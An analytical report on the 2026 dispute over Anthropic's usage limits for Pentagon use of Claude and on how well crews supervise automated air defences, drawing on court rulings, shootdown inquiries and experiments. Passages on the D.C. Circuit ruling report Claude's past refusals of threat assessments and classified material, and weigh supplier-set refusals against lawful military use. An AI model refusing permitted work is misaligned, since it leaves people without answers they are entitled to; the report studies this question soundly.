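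He objected to domestic mass surveillance for a different reason. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. More reliable models would strengthen this objection, though they should weaken the objection to autonomous weapons.

### The government's measures

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred defence contractors from any commercial activity with it.

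Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the reasons in a memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that it had asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The next day, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it hard to reconcile that email with his description of Anthropic as hostile.

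The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two laws and two results

Anthropic sued over one designation in California and the other in Washington. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the second designation. It thought the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" mattered less than keeping judges out of wartime AI procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

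On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the law in her case covered sabotage by an adversary, a description that didn't fit Anthropic. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

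The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

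The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court's majority relied instead on the model's training, possible future updates and past refusals. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that supports the ruling, says the refusals involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Anthropic later resolved the problems with refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

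The majority's concern is reasonable as engineering, since a well-meant refusal still leaves a crew without the answer it needs. But AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the ruling could affect many suppliers. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That probably overstates the law's reach a little, because the Secretary must also find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

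The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the court still undecided, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Vincent (2026) had already reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work to other suppliers.

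Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". The prohibitions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record, and he did not explain the difference.

### What does NSPM-11 say about suppliers?

NSPM-11, the June White House memorandum that also ordered the update to the autonomous weapons directive, turns the Pentagon's complaint into general policy. It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which personnel depend. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade the system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

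As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes work as a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to one year for reasons such as operational needs or testing, and must report each exception to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

The memorandum bans the capability to stop a system but doesn't expressly ban usage limits. A contractual promise that the supplier can't enforce technically doesn't give it that capability, but an agency could argue that a refusal trained into the model does give the supplier that capability. The same section requires AI to be reliable, which the memorandum defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A supplier that thinks its model can't select targets reliably could cite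 this requirement to support its limit.

### What did OpenAI, Google and xAI accept?

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement as Anthropic's relationship with the department collapsed. The contract language OpenAI published allows all lawful uses and bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

That condition adds very little for missile defence unless the Pentagon or Congress later requires a person to approve each shot. OpenAI also said that it would provide the models only through the cloud, with its own safety checks. Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in Judge Lin's order. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his view deserves somewhat less weight.

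Google and xAI have also reportedly accepted lawful-use terms, but neither appears to have published its full contract. Without the text, it is hard to tell whether any remaining limits bind the Pentagon or only state the company's hopes for how it will act.

### What can a supplier enforce?

A supplier has four main tools, and each weakens when the customer runs the model.

| Tool | If the supplier runs the model | If the customer runs the model |
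| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | It may be able to compare actual use with the terms | It depends on what the customer tells it |
| Model training | The model may refuse some requests, and the supplier can replace it | The refusals remain, but the customer decides whether to install a replacement |
| Access controls and monitoring | It can restrict accounts and block some requests | The customer controls the accounts and records |
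| Hosting | It can suspend the service | It has no off switch |

Claude Gov is close to the right-hand column. Judge Lin found that its usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technically. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

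A supplier in this position can sue if it learns of a breach, although secrecy makes it unlikely to learn of one. It can also decline to provide the next model, which gives it leverage when models improve quickly. But that leverage takes months to have an effect, and a battery may fire in seconds.

A more basic limitation of training is that a model labeling radar tracks may have no information about whether its labels go to an operator's screen or straight to a launcher. The supplier of one component can't guarantee human release unless it also controls or inspects the rest of the system.

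A supplier has the most control when it hosts the model on its own servers, but this arrangement suits air defence poorly. If a launcher depends on a company's distant servers, a jammed link or a contract dispute could disable it. Also, as a supplier becomes better able to enforce its limit, its control comes closer to the outside veto that the Pentagon fears.

### Testing both positions on a missile raid

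Suppose an airbase uses a supplier's model to separate hostile drones and missiles from other traffic. The contract requires a person to approve each shot the model proposes. Forty threats arrive in one minute, but the crew can approve only about six launches in that time. The commander wants to switch to supervised automatic fire, which is lawful in this case but would breach the contract.

The argument from reliability is that a developer knows its model's faults and shouldn't supply the model for a task it is likely to get wrong. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's limits came from knowing how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing military expertise.

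A model's errors give its supplier a good reason to refuse the sale or disclose the error rate, but a weaker reason to decide for the commander whether a human must approve each shot. Suppose the model labels 1 in 20 friendly aircraft as hostile. If 40 friendly aircraft are nearby, it will mislabel two on average, and automatic fire could kill everyone aboard. If the airspace is closed and no friendly aircraft is flying, the same fault does no harm. Even a supplier that knows the error rate would need the commander's knowledge of who is in the air to judge the risk.

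But if nobody has measured the error rate in similar conditions, the commander can't make this comparison either, and the supplier's caution deserves much more weight. Amodei's public statement gives no error rates. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use, so they could also provide error rates, but their tests would need to include crowded airspace and saturation attacks.

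The opposing argument is that elected governments should set the rules for using force. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and if each supplier sets its own limits, a battery's rules will depend on which company won the contract. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

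The argument is strong in the case of the raid, where people on the base may die because of a limit their government did not choose. But a government's authority to permit automatic fire doesn't make the model accurate or, by itself, oblige a company to sell one. Congress is also part of the elected government. If it required human approval for some shots, "any lawful use" would be subject to that requirement, and the limit would apply to every supplier.

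Anthropic's actual limit might not have blocked this defence. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", but a supervisor with a working veto remains on the loop. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" might not cover a shot at an uncrewed missile either. An air defence contract would have to settle both points in advance.

The parties would also have to settle exceptions in advance. In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for authorisation to cross one of their limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But an exception that required a call during an attack would be useless against a missile 30 seconds from impact. The parties could instead set the conditions beforehand,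 much as an Aegis captain does.

The supplier could also limit its model without limiting the launcher. The model would propose targets only in manual mode, and the base would keep an older automatic mode that uses measured speed, height and direction. In the raid, the commander would lose the model's help but could still fire automatically. This should work reasonably well against fast missiles, but it would work much less well against slow drones that the older system can't tell from civilian ones. A base would be most likely to want the model's help against such drones.

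## How well do people supervise automated defences?

Inquiries into mistaken shootdowns give some reason to doubt that people will use control over a shot well. Commanders, legislators and AI suppliers mostly assume they will when arguing over who should have that control. In one case, a crew approved a machine's wrong recommendation. In another, nobody vetoed a wrong engagement in time. In a third, the crew misread correct data and shot down an airliner. A measure that prevents one of these failures can make another more likely, so it helps to consider them separately.

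### The Tornado: approving a wrong recommendation

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a symbol on the battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic challenge. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

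The inquiry describes the crew deciding and launching, which suggests that a person was in the loop. Even if the battery was in automatic mode, a minute was long enough to intervene. But the crew had no reason to hold fire. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault that its own crew didn't know about.

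Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the inquiry thought Patriot would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. But the crew followed their Army training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on spotting false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

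### The F/A-18: a veto that nobody used

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

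On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the batteries should prepare to engage, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to search for a missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

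The standby arrangement was a sensible attempt to put a person back in the loop. It failed because the order to prepare a launcher was also, in effect, the order to shoot, and the director either didn't know this or forgot it. Separate commands for preparing and firing would have made the mistake much harder to make.

Somebody could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board thought the director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this judgement hindsight bias, and doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The military took more than 20 months to release its report (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

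### Why the crews trusted Patriot

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But its operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

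These numbers help explain how a system can be reliable overall but unreliable when it identifies a missile. Patriot mistakenly engaged aircraft only twice in 41,000 sorties, or once in 20,500. But because there were only nine real missiles, those two mistakes made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements. An operator who believes Patriot is almost never wrong about aircraft is right about a track chosen at random, but badly wrong about one that Patriot has just labelled as a missile.

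Besides the operators and the automation, the board blamed the encrypted identification system, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft also shared much less information than people assumed. The confusion was not confined to automated weapons. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

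Hawley puts more weight on how the Army used Patriot. When the system entered service in 1984, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for manual engagement. Patriot's apparent success in the war made the Army complacent. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the dangers of supervising automation. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

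Hawley argues that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise automated defences effectively. Operators who only monitor a system have less to do, lose track of the situation, and need time to catch up when something goes wrong. He also argues that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Hawley has some stake in this interpretation because he had warned the Army and been ignored, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both support its central claim about misplaced trust.

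### The *Vincennes*: misreading a machine that was right

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty later examined the ship's recordings, which showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But people in the combat information centre reported that the aircraft was descending and associated it with a military code. The captain came to believe an Iranian F-14 was attacking. He had less than four minutes to decide, and ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on board.

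The inquiry concluded that stress and expectation had probably distorted how the crew read the data. The crew knew that F-14s were operating from Bandar Abbas, and the gun battle made an attack seem likely. Aegis had made the mistake easier, because its large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, somebody had to read the altitude from a small screen and compare it with an earlier reading.

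"Overriding a correct machine" is a slightly loose description, since Aegis displayed correct data but gave the captain no recommendation to hold fire. Still, more human authority would not have helped, because people already controlled the decision to fire. More time might have helped, as might a display that clearly showed when an aircraft was climbing.

### The *Gettysburg*: wrong labels and a late order

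The US cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 when it fired two missiles at returning F/A-18s. One destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet.

The ship's systems showed the two aircraft as "unknown" instead of friendly, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and observers on board believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the group. Both the identification system and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been failing for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had just changed and that the new operators didn't know about the identification fault. They did have other data indicating that the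 aircraft were friendly.

The Navy's investigators attributed the shot to the captain's decision, so a person was in the loop. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that they found the decision wrong given all the information available to him, and that his team failed to help him regain an accurate picture of the situation. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days.

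The order to stop firing also came late. At 11:25 p.m. Zulu time, the strike group's military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the ship had reported a missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so even a prompt order might have come too late to stop the second, unless the crew destroyed that missile in flight. But in five minutes the ship could have shot down several more aircraft. It targeted a third jet but did not fire.

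| Case | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Release of the shot | Chance to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | They were under attack | By the crew | About a minute before launch |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A false ballistic missile | Launchers were only getting ready | Automatic | By keeping launchers on standby, or aborting in flight |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A fighter was attacking | By the captain's order | Less than four minutes before launch |
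| F/A-18, 2024 | Unknown contacts | Friendly aircraft had landed and a missile was coming | By the captain's decision | Before launch, or perhaps by aborting in flight |

### The 2026 Gulf fighting

The war with Iran has produced more friendly fire, but so far very little evidence about how well people supervise automated defences. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service now lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses.

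People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible for the loss of the US F-15s (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). If so, a pilot probably made the mistake, and the losses shouldn't be counted as evidence against automatic fire.

A blast in Bahrain on 9 March, which injured 32 people, is also hard to interpret. Deccan Chronicle's *Bahrain Blast Linked to Likely US-Run Patriot Missile* (2026) reports that academic researchers concluded a US-operated Patriot battery had probably fired the interceptor involved. ARY News' *Bahrain cites air defense role in March 9 Iranian drone incident* reports that Bahrain says the Patriot intercepted an Iranian drone and prevented a worse disaster, while Central Command denied that a Patriot had missed and hit homes. None of these accounts shows which mode the battery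 was in or what its operators saw.

The most recent case is an American F-16 that crashed in the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The cause is not yet known, but Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire brought it down, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). i24NEWS's *US military examines possible friendly fire in F-16 crash off Oman* (2026) reports that the pilot ejected and was rescued from Omani waters.

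### The vetoes nobody counts

Accidents are a badly biased sample, because a wrong shot that kills somebody leads to an inquiry, while an operator who looks twice at a track and holds fire may leave no public record. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot close calls in 1991, but nobody appears to have counted them. Someone may have intervened successfully to save the *Gettysburg*'s third target, or the jet may have landed in time.

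The two mistaken Patriot engagements of 2003 could therefore have happened whether crews caught none of the system's mistakes or 98 out of 100. Studies of disasters can't establish which. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, takes its cases from the shootdowns of three airliners and the Patriot losses. This is a reasonable way to learn how supervision fails, but it can't show how often it does.

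### What experiments add

Experimenters can control how many errors a machine makes and count how many of them people catch. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

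The missed events resemble a supervisor failing to veto an engagement, and the wrong actions resemble the Patriot crew accepting the false label on the Tornado. The size of the effect probably differs for real crews, because students in a laboratory have little training and nothing at stake, whereas a Patriot crew that hesitates over a real missile may die.

High reliability can reduce vigilance. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers do several flight tasks at once while automation monitored the engines. The volunteers detected about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. A defence that works well for months gives its operators the same constant reliability.

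*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a larger and more recent experiment that is closer to air defence. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries were asked to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more.

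The experimenters measured people's knowledge of AI and did not assign it at random, so something else about those people might explain the pattern. The result therefore does not show that a short course on AI is worse than none. The participants were also members of the public, working without a crew or commander and not under missile attack.

There is less research on military users. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias among the common objections to military decision aids and cites a 2026 empirical study by Lushenko, but that study concerns strategic-level decisions, not firing consoles. The paper also argues that criticisms of one type of military AI don't always apply to another, which is a good reason not to assume that a missile crew would make errors at the rate measured in a cockpit experiment. The experiments support the claim that these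 errors occur and vary with conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a trained crew would make them.

### Which mistakes each arrangement invites

A person in the loop can easily approve a wrong recommendation, because the machine has done most of the assessment and agreeing takes little effort. On the loop, a supervisor can miss a veto, since they have to notice the error and act before a deadline. A nervous supervisor may also veto shots at real missiles. Hawley warns about this too, describing operators who trust the automation too little and don't give it the freedom it needs in a saturation attack.

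The *Vincennes* error requires that people can start an engagement the machine has not proposed. A supervisor who can only veto may let a mistaken shot through but can't add one. A defence could therefore fire only when the operator approves and a fixed set of conditions is met. As Scharre argued, well-written conditions would have protected Flight 655. But either the machine or the operator could then block a shot at a real threat, so the arrangement would suit a quiet patrol much better than a raid.

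### Which remedies work?

Training helps if it includes the machine's failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice significantly more carefully afterwards, but the training did not eliminate insufficient checking.

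The Army did something similar after 2003, teaching Patriot crews that the system could be wrong, showing them incidents like the shootdowns and instructing them to question its classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same kind of incident still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He partly blamed courses that were not much longer than before and postings that moved people on before they became experts. This gives little support for relying on training alone, but without error rates from before and after the training, which he does not give, we can't rule out that the crews improved.

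**Displays** have better experimental support. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid for detecting ice on an aircraft. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence updated continuously. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. A similar display might have helped the Tornado crew if Patriot's confidence had fallen when the track fitted only a very broad definition. Such a display would not help when the software has high confidence in a wrong answer.

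**A smaller workload** also seems to help. In the experiment by Parasuraman and his colleagues, people whose only job was to monitor the automation caught nearly all its failures. A commander could likewise give one person the sole task of looking for reasons not to fire. This is practical on a cruiser, but a saturation attack could still give that person too many tracks to examine.

**Forced justification** makes operators answer for their decisions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. An air-defence crew could be required to state one piece of evidence besides the machine's label before firing at an aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, so it could have tried this. If a crew had only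 four seconds, the requirement would mostly delay the shot, and an operator might learn to recite the same reason every time.

Some of the most useful changes may be to identification equipment and procedures rather than to the supervisor's psychology. After reviewing the British inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The US Navy told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the *Gettysburg* incident and had begun 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. Better identification gives operators something to check the system's label against, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado largely lacked. The Navy has published no measured reduction in mistaken engagements, and these are so rare that a reduction could take years to detect.

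The most drastic remedy came after the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Hawley thinks getting approval would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile. Patriot didn't fire again in that war. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

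## Can meaningful human control survive machine speed?

A supervisor's time to stop a shot depends mainly on how far away the defence detects the threat and how fast the threat is moving. The longest possible veto window is

> (detection range − intercept range) / threat speed − processing time − interceptor flight time

The first term is the time the threat takes to fly from where it is detected to where the interceptor must meet it. The computer uses some of this time to track and identify the threat and assign a weapon, and the interceptor uses some to reach the meeting point. A person can use the rest if the launcher waits until the last moment.

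### A worked example

If a ship's radar is 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 27.6 km away. Engineers estimate this distance in kilometres as 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with heights in metres, which here is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24).

Suppose the computer needs 8 seconds and the interceptor, flying at 900 metres per second, has to hit the missile 5 km from the ship, a flight of 5.6 seconds. A missile at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, takes 75.3 seconds to fly the other 22.6 km, which leaves a window of about 62 seconds. A missile at 900 metres per second takes 25.1 seconds, which leaves about 12 seconds.

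| Threat | Window for one | Window for each of ten at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile at 300 m/s | 62 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Missile at 900 m/s | 12 seconds | 1 second |
| Drone at 50 m/s, detected at 27.6 km | 7 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Drone at 50 m/s, detected at 8 km | 46 seconds | 5 seconds |

These figures are for a favorable case, in which the radar detects each missile as soon as it clears the horizon and the crew needs no time for a second shot. If the crew wants to fire, spend one second checking the result and fire again, the window against the slower missile shrinks from 62 seconds to 53. Against the faster missile, a second shot is impossible even with no human involved, because the first interceptor would have to leave the launcher more than one second before the computer had finished its work.

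Dividing the 12-second window by ten assumes that all ten threats appear together and that one supervisor examines them in turn. The supervisor could instead judge the raid as a whole. That would leave all 12 seconds to decide whether the ship is under attack, but not enough time to notice that one of the tracks is a friendly jet.

A navy can lengthen the window. Against the faster missile, raising the radar to 40 metres extends the window from 12 seconds to 20, while halving the processing time extends it to 16. Using an interceptor that the crew can destroy in flight adds up to 5.6 seconds, and doubling the interceptor's speed adds less than 3.

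*Meaning-less Human Control* reports that Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that current reaction times left "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence. If AI identifies the threat faster, the operator has more time to think, unless the launcher also fires sooner.

### What Article 36 asked for

Whether twelve seconds is enough depends on what the person is supposed to do in that time. The best-known standard is "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes the term to Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews. The organisation introduced it in a 2013 paper on British policy.

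*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control.

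The first premise excludes almost no existing missile defence, because a person has at least switched the system on. The second is stricter and can exclude even a weapon that waits for a person to approve every shot.

According to Article 36's summary of the paper, control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. The summary places these safeguards before, during and after the use of a weapon. In another briefing, *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016), Article 36 asked the British government to support meaningful human control over "every individual attack".

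In the worked example, a supervisor with 62 seconds could compare the track with the flight schedule, try to call the pilot and look at a second sensor. In 12 seconds, the supervisor might manage one of these. With ten fast missiles and one second for each, the supervisor can only press the button or leave it alone, which does not satisfy the second premise. Requiring approval instead of allowing a veto would change what happens if the supervisor does nothing, but it would not make the supervisor more aware of the situation.

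Whether human control is meaningful depends largely on what counts as one attack. If every shot at a missile is a separate attack, a crew facing the ten fast missiles has no meaningful control over any shot. If defending the ship against the raid is a single attack, the crew has 12 seconds to exercise control, in addition to any decisions it made beforehand. The definition also matters for governments, because Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at one international meeting, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*.

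It may be unfair to expect the phrase "meaningful human control" to settle this, because Article 36 (2016) wrote that it had always presented the term as an approach for structuring debate. But a treaty that required control over each attack would have to define where one attack ends and the next begins.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, published a different account of meaningful human control, building on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. (The introduction to Liu and Xu's chapter credits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven with the term, but it came from Article 36, as a later section says.) As Liu and Xu summarise the theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons for and against acting.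 A driver who would brake for a child is in control of the car in this sense even when there are no children on the road.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

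For the ship, tracking means that the defence fires at missiles and would hold fire if the object were a friendly jet. Tracking does not require a veto, so a launcher that fires a tenth of a second after detection could satisfy it if its firing conditions reliably separate missiles from aircraft. An object moving at 900 metres per second and 5 metres above the sea is easy to classify, because no crewed aircraft flies like that. But a jet can reach 300 metres per second, so the slower missile is easier to confuse with one, especially if the radar misjudges its height.

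The crew can also know things that the computer doesn't, such as that a pilot with a broken transponder is on the way home. An automatic launcher can't use that information unless somebody enters it into the system, but a 62-second window gives the supervisor time to stop the shot.

Tracing depends on finding a person who understood the system. An Aegis captain who helped write the conditions for automatic fire, and watched the crew test them against ordinary traffic, is a good candidate. Such a person is much harder to find in the case of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003. Its crew trusted a label based on criteria that the designers had drawn very broadly. They had a minute to decide, but that did not give them the understanding that tracing requires.

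So the two accounts can disagree about the same weapon. Article 36 would look for a timely chance to intervene, while a launcher without one could still satisfy the Delft account. The Delft account better explains why a fast machine might be under control and a slow human decision might not be. It is less useful as a legal test, because a system can respond to some reasons and miss others, and the two conditions don't specify how responsive it must be. A government could set a threshold, for example by measuring how often the defence fires at friendly aircraft in trials, but it would have to choose the acceptable rate itself.

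### Has practice emptied the term?

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that decades of automated air defence have already weakened human control. They call it meaningless in two senses. Operators often can't deliberate because of air defence systems' speed and complexity and the demands placed on operators. Control has also come to mean less as militaries have automated one task after another.

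They examined 28 air defence systems, looked closely at failures involving four, and adapted the roboticist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale of human control. At one level, the program selects a target and needs a person's approval, and at the next, the person has a limited time to veto. They argue that this difference can disappear in practice when a defence runs at machine speed.

If the operator does nothing, a launcher that needs approval holds fire, while a launcher with a timed veto shoots. But the quality of the operator's judgement may be the same in both cases. An operator who approves a shot in one second has thought about it no more than one who declines to veto it.

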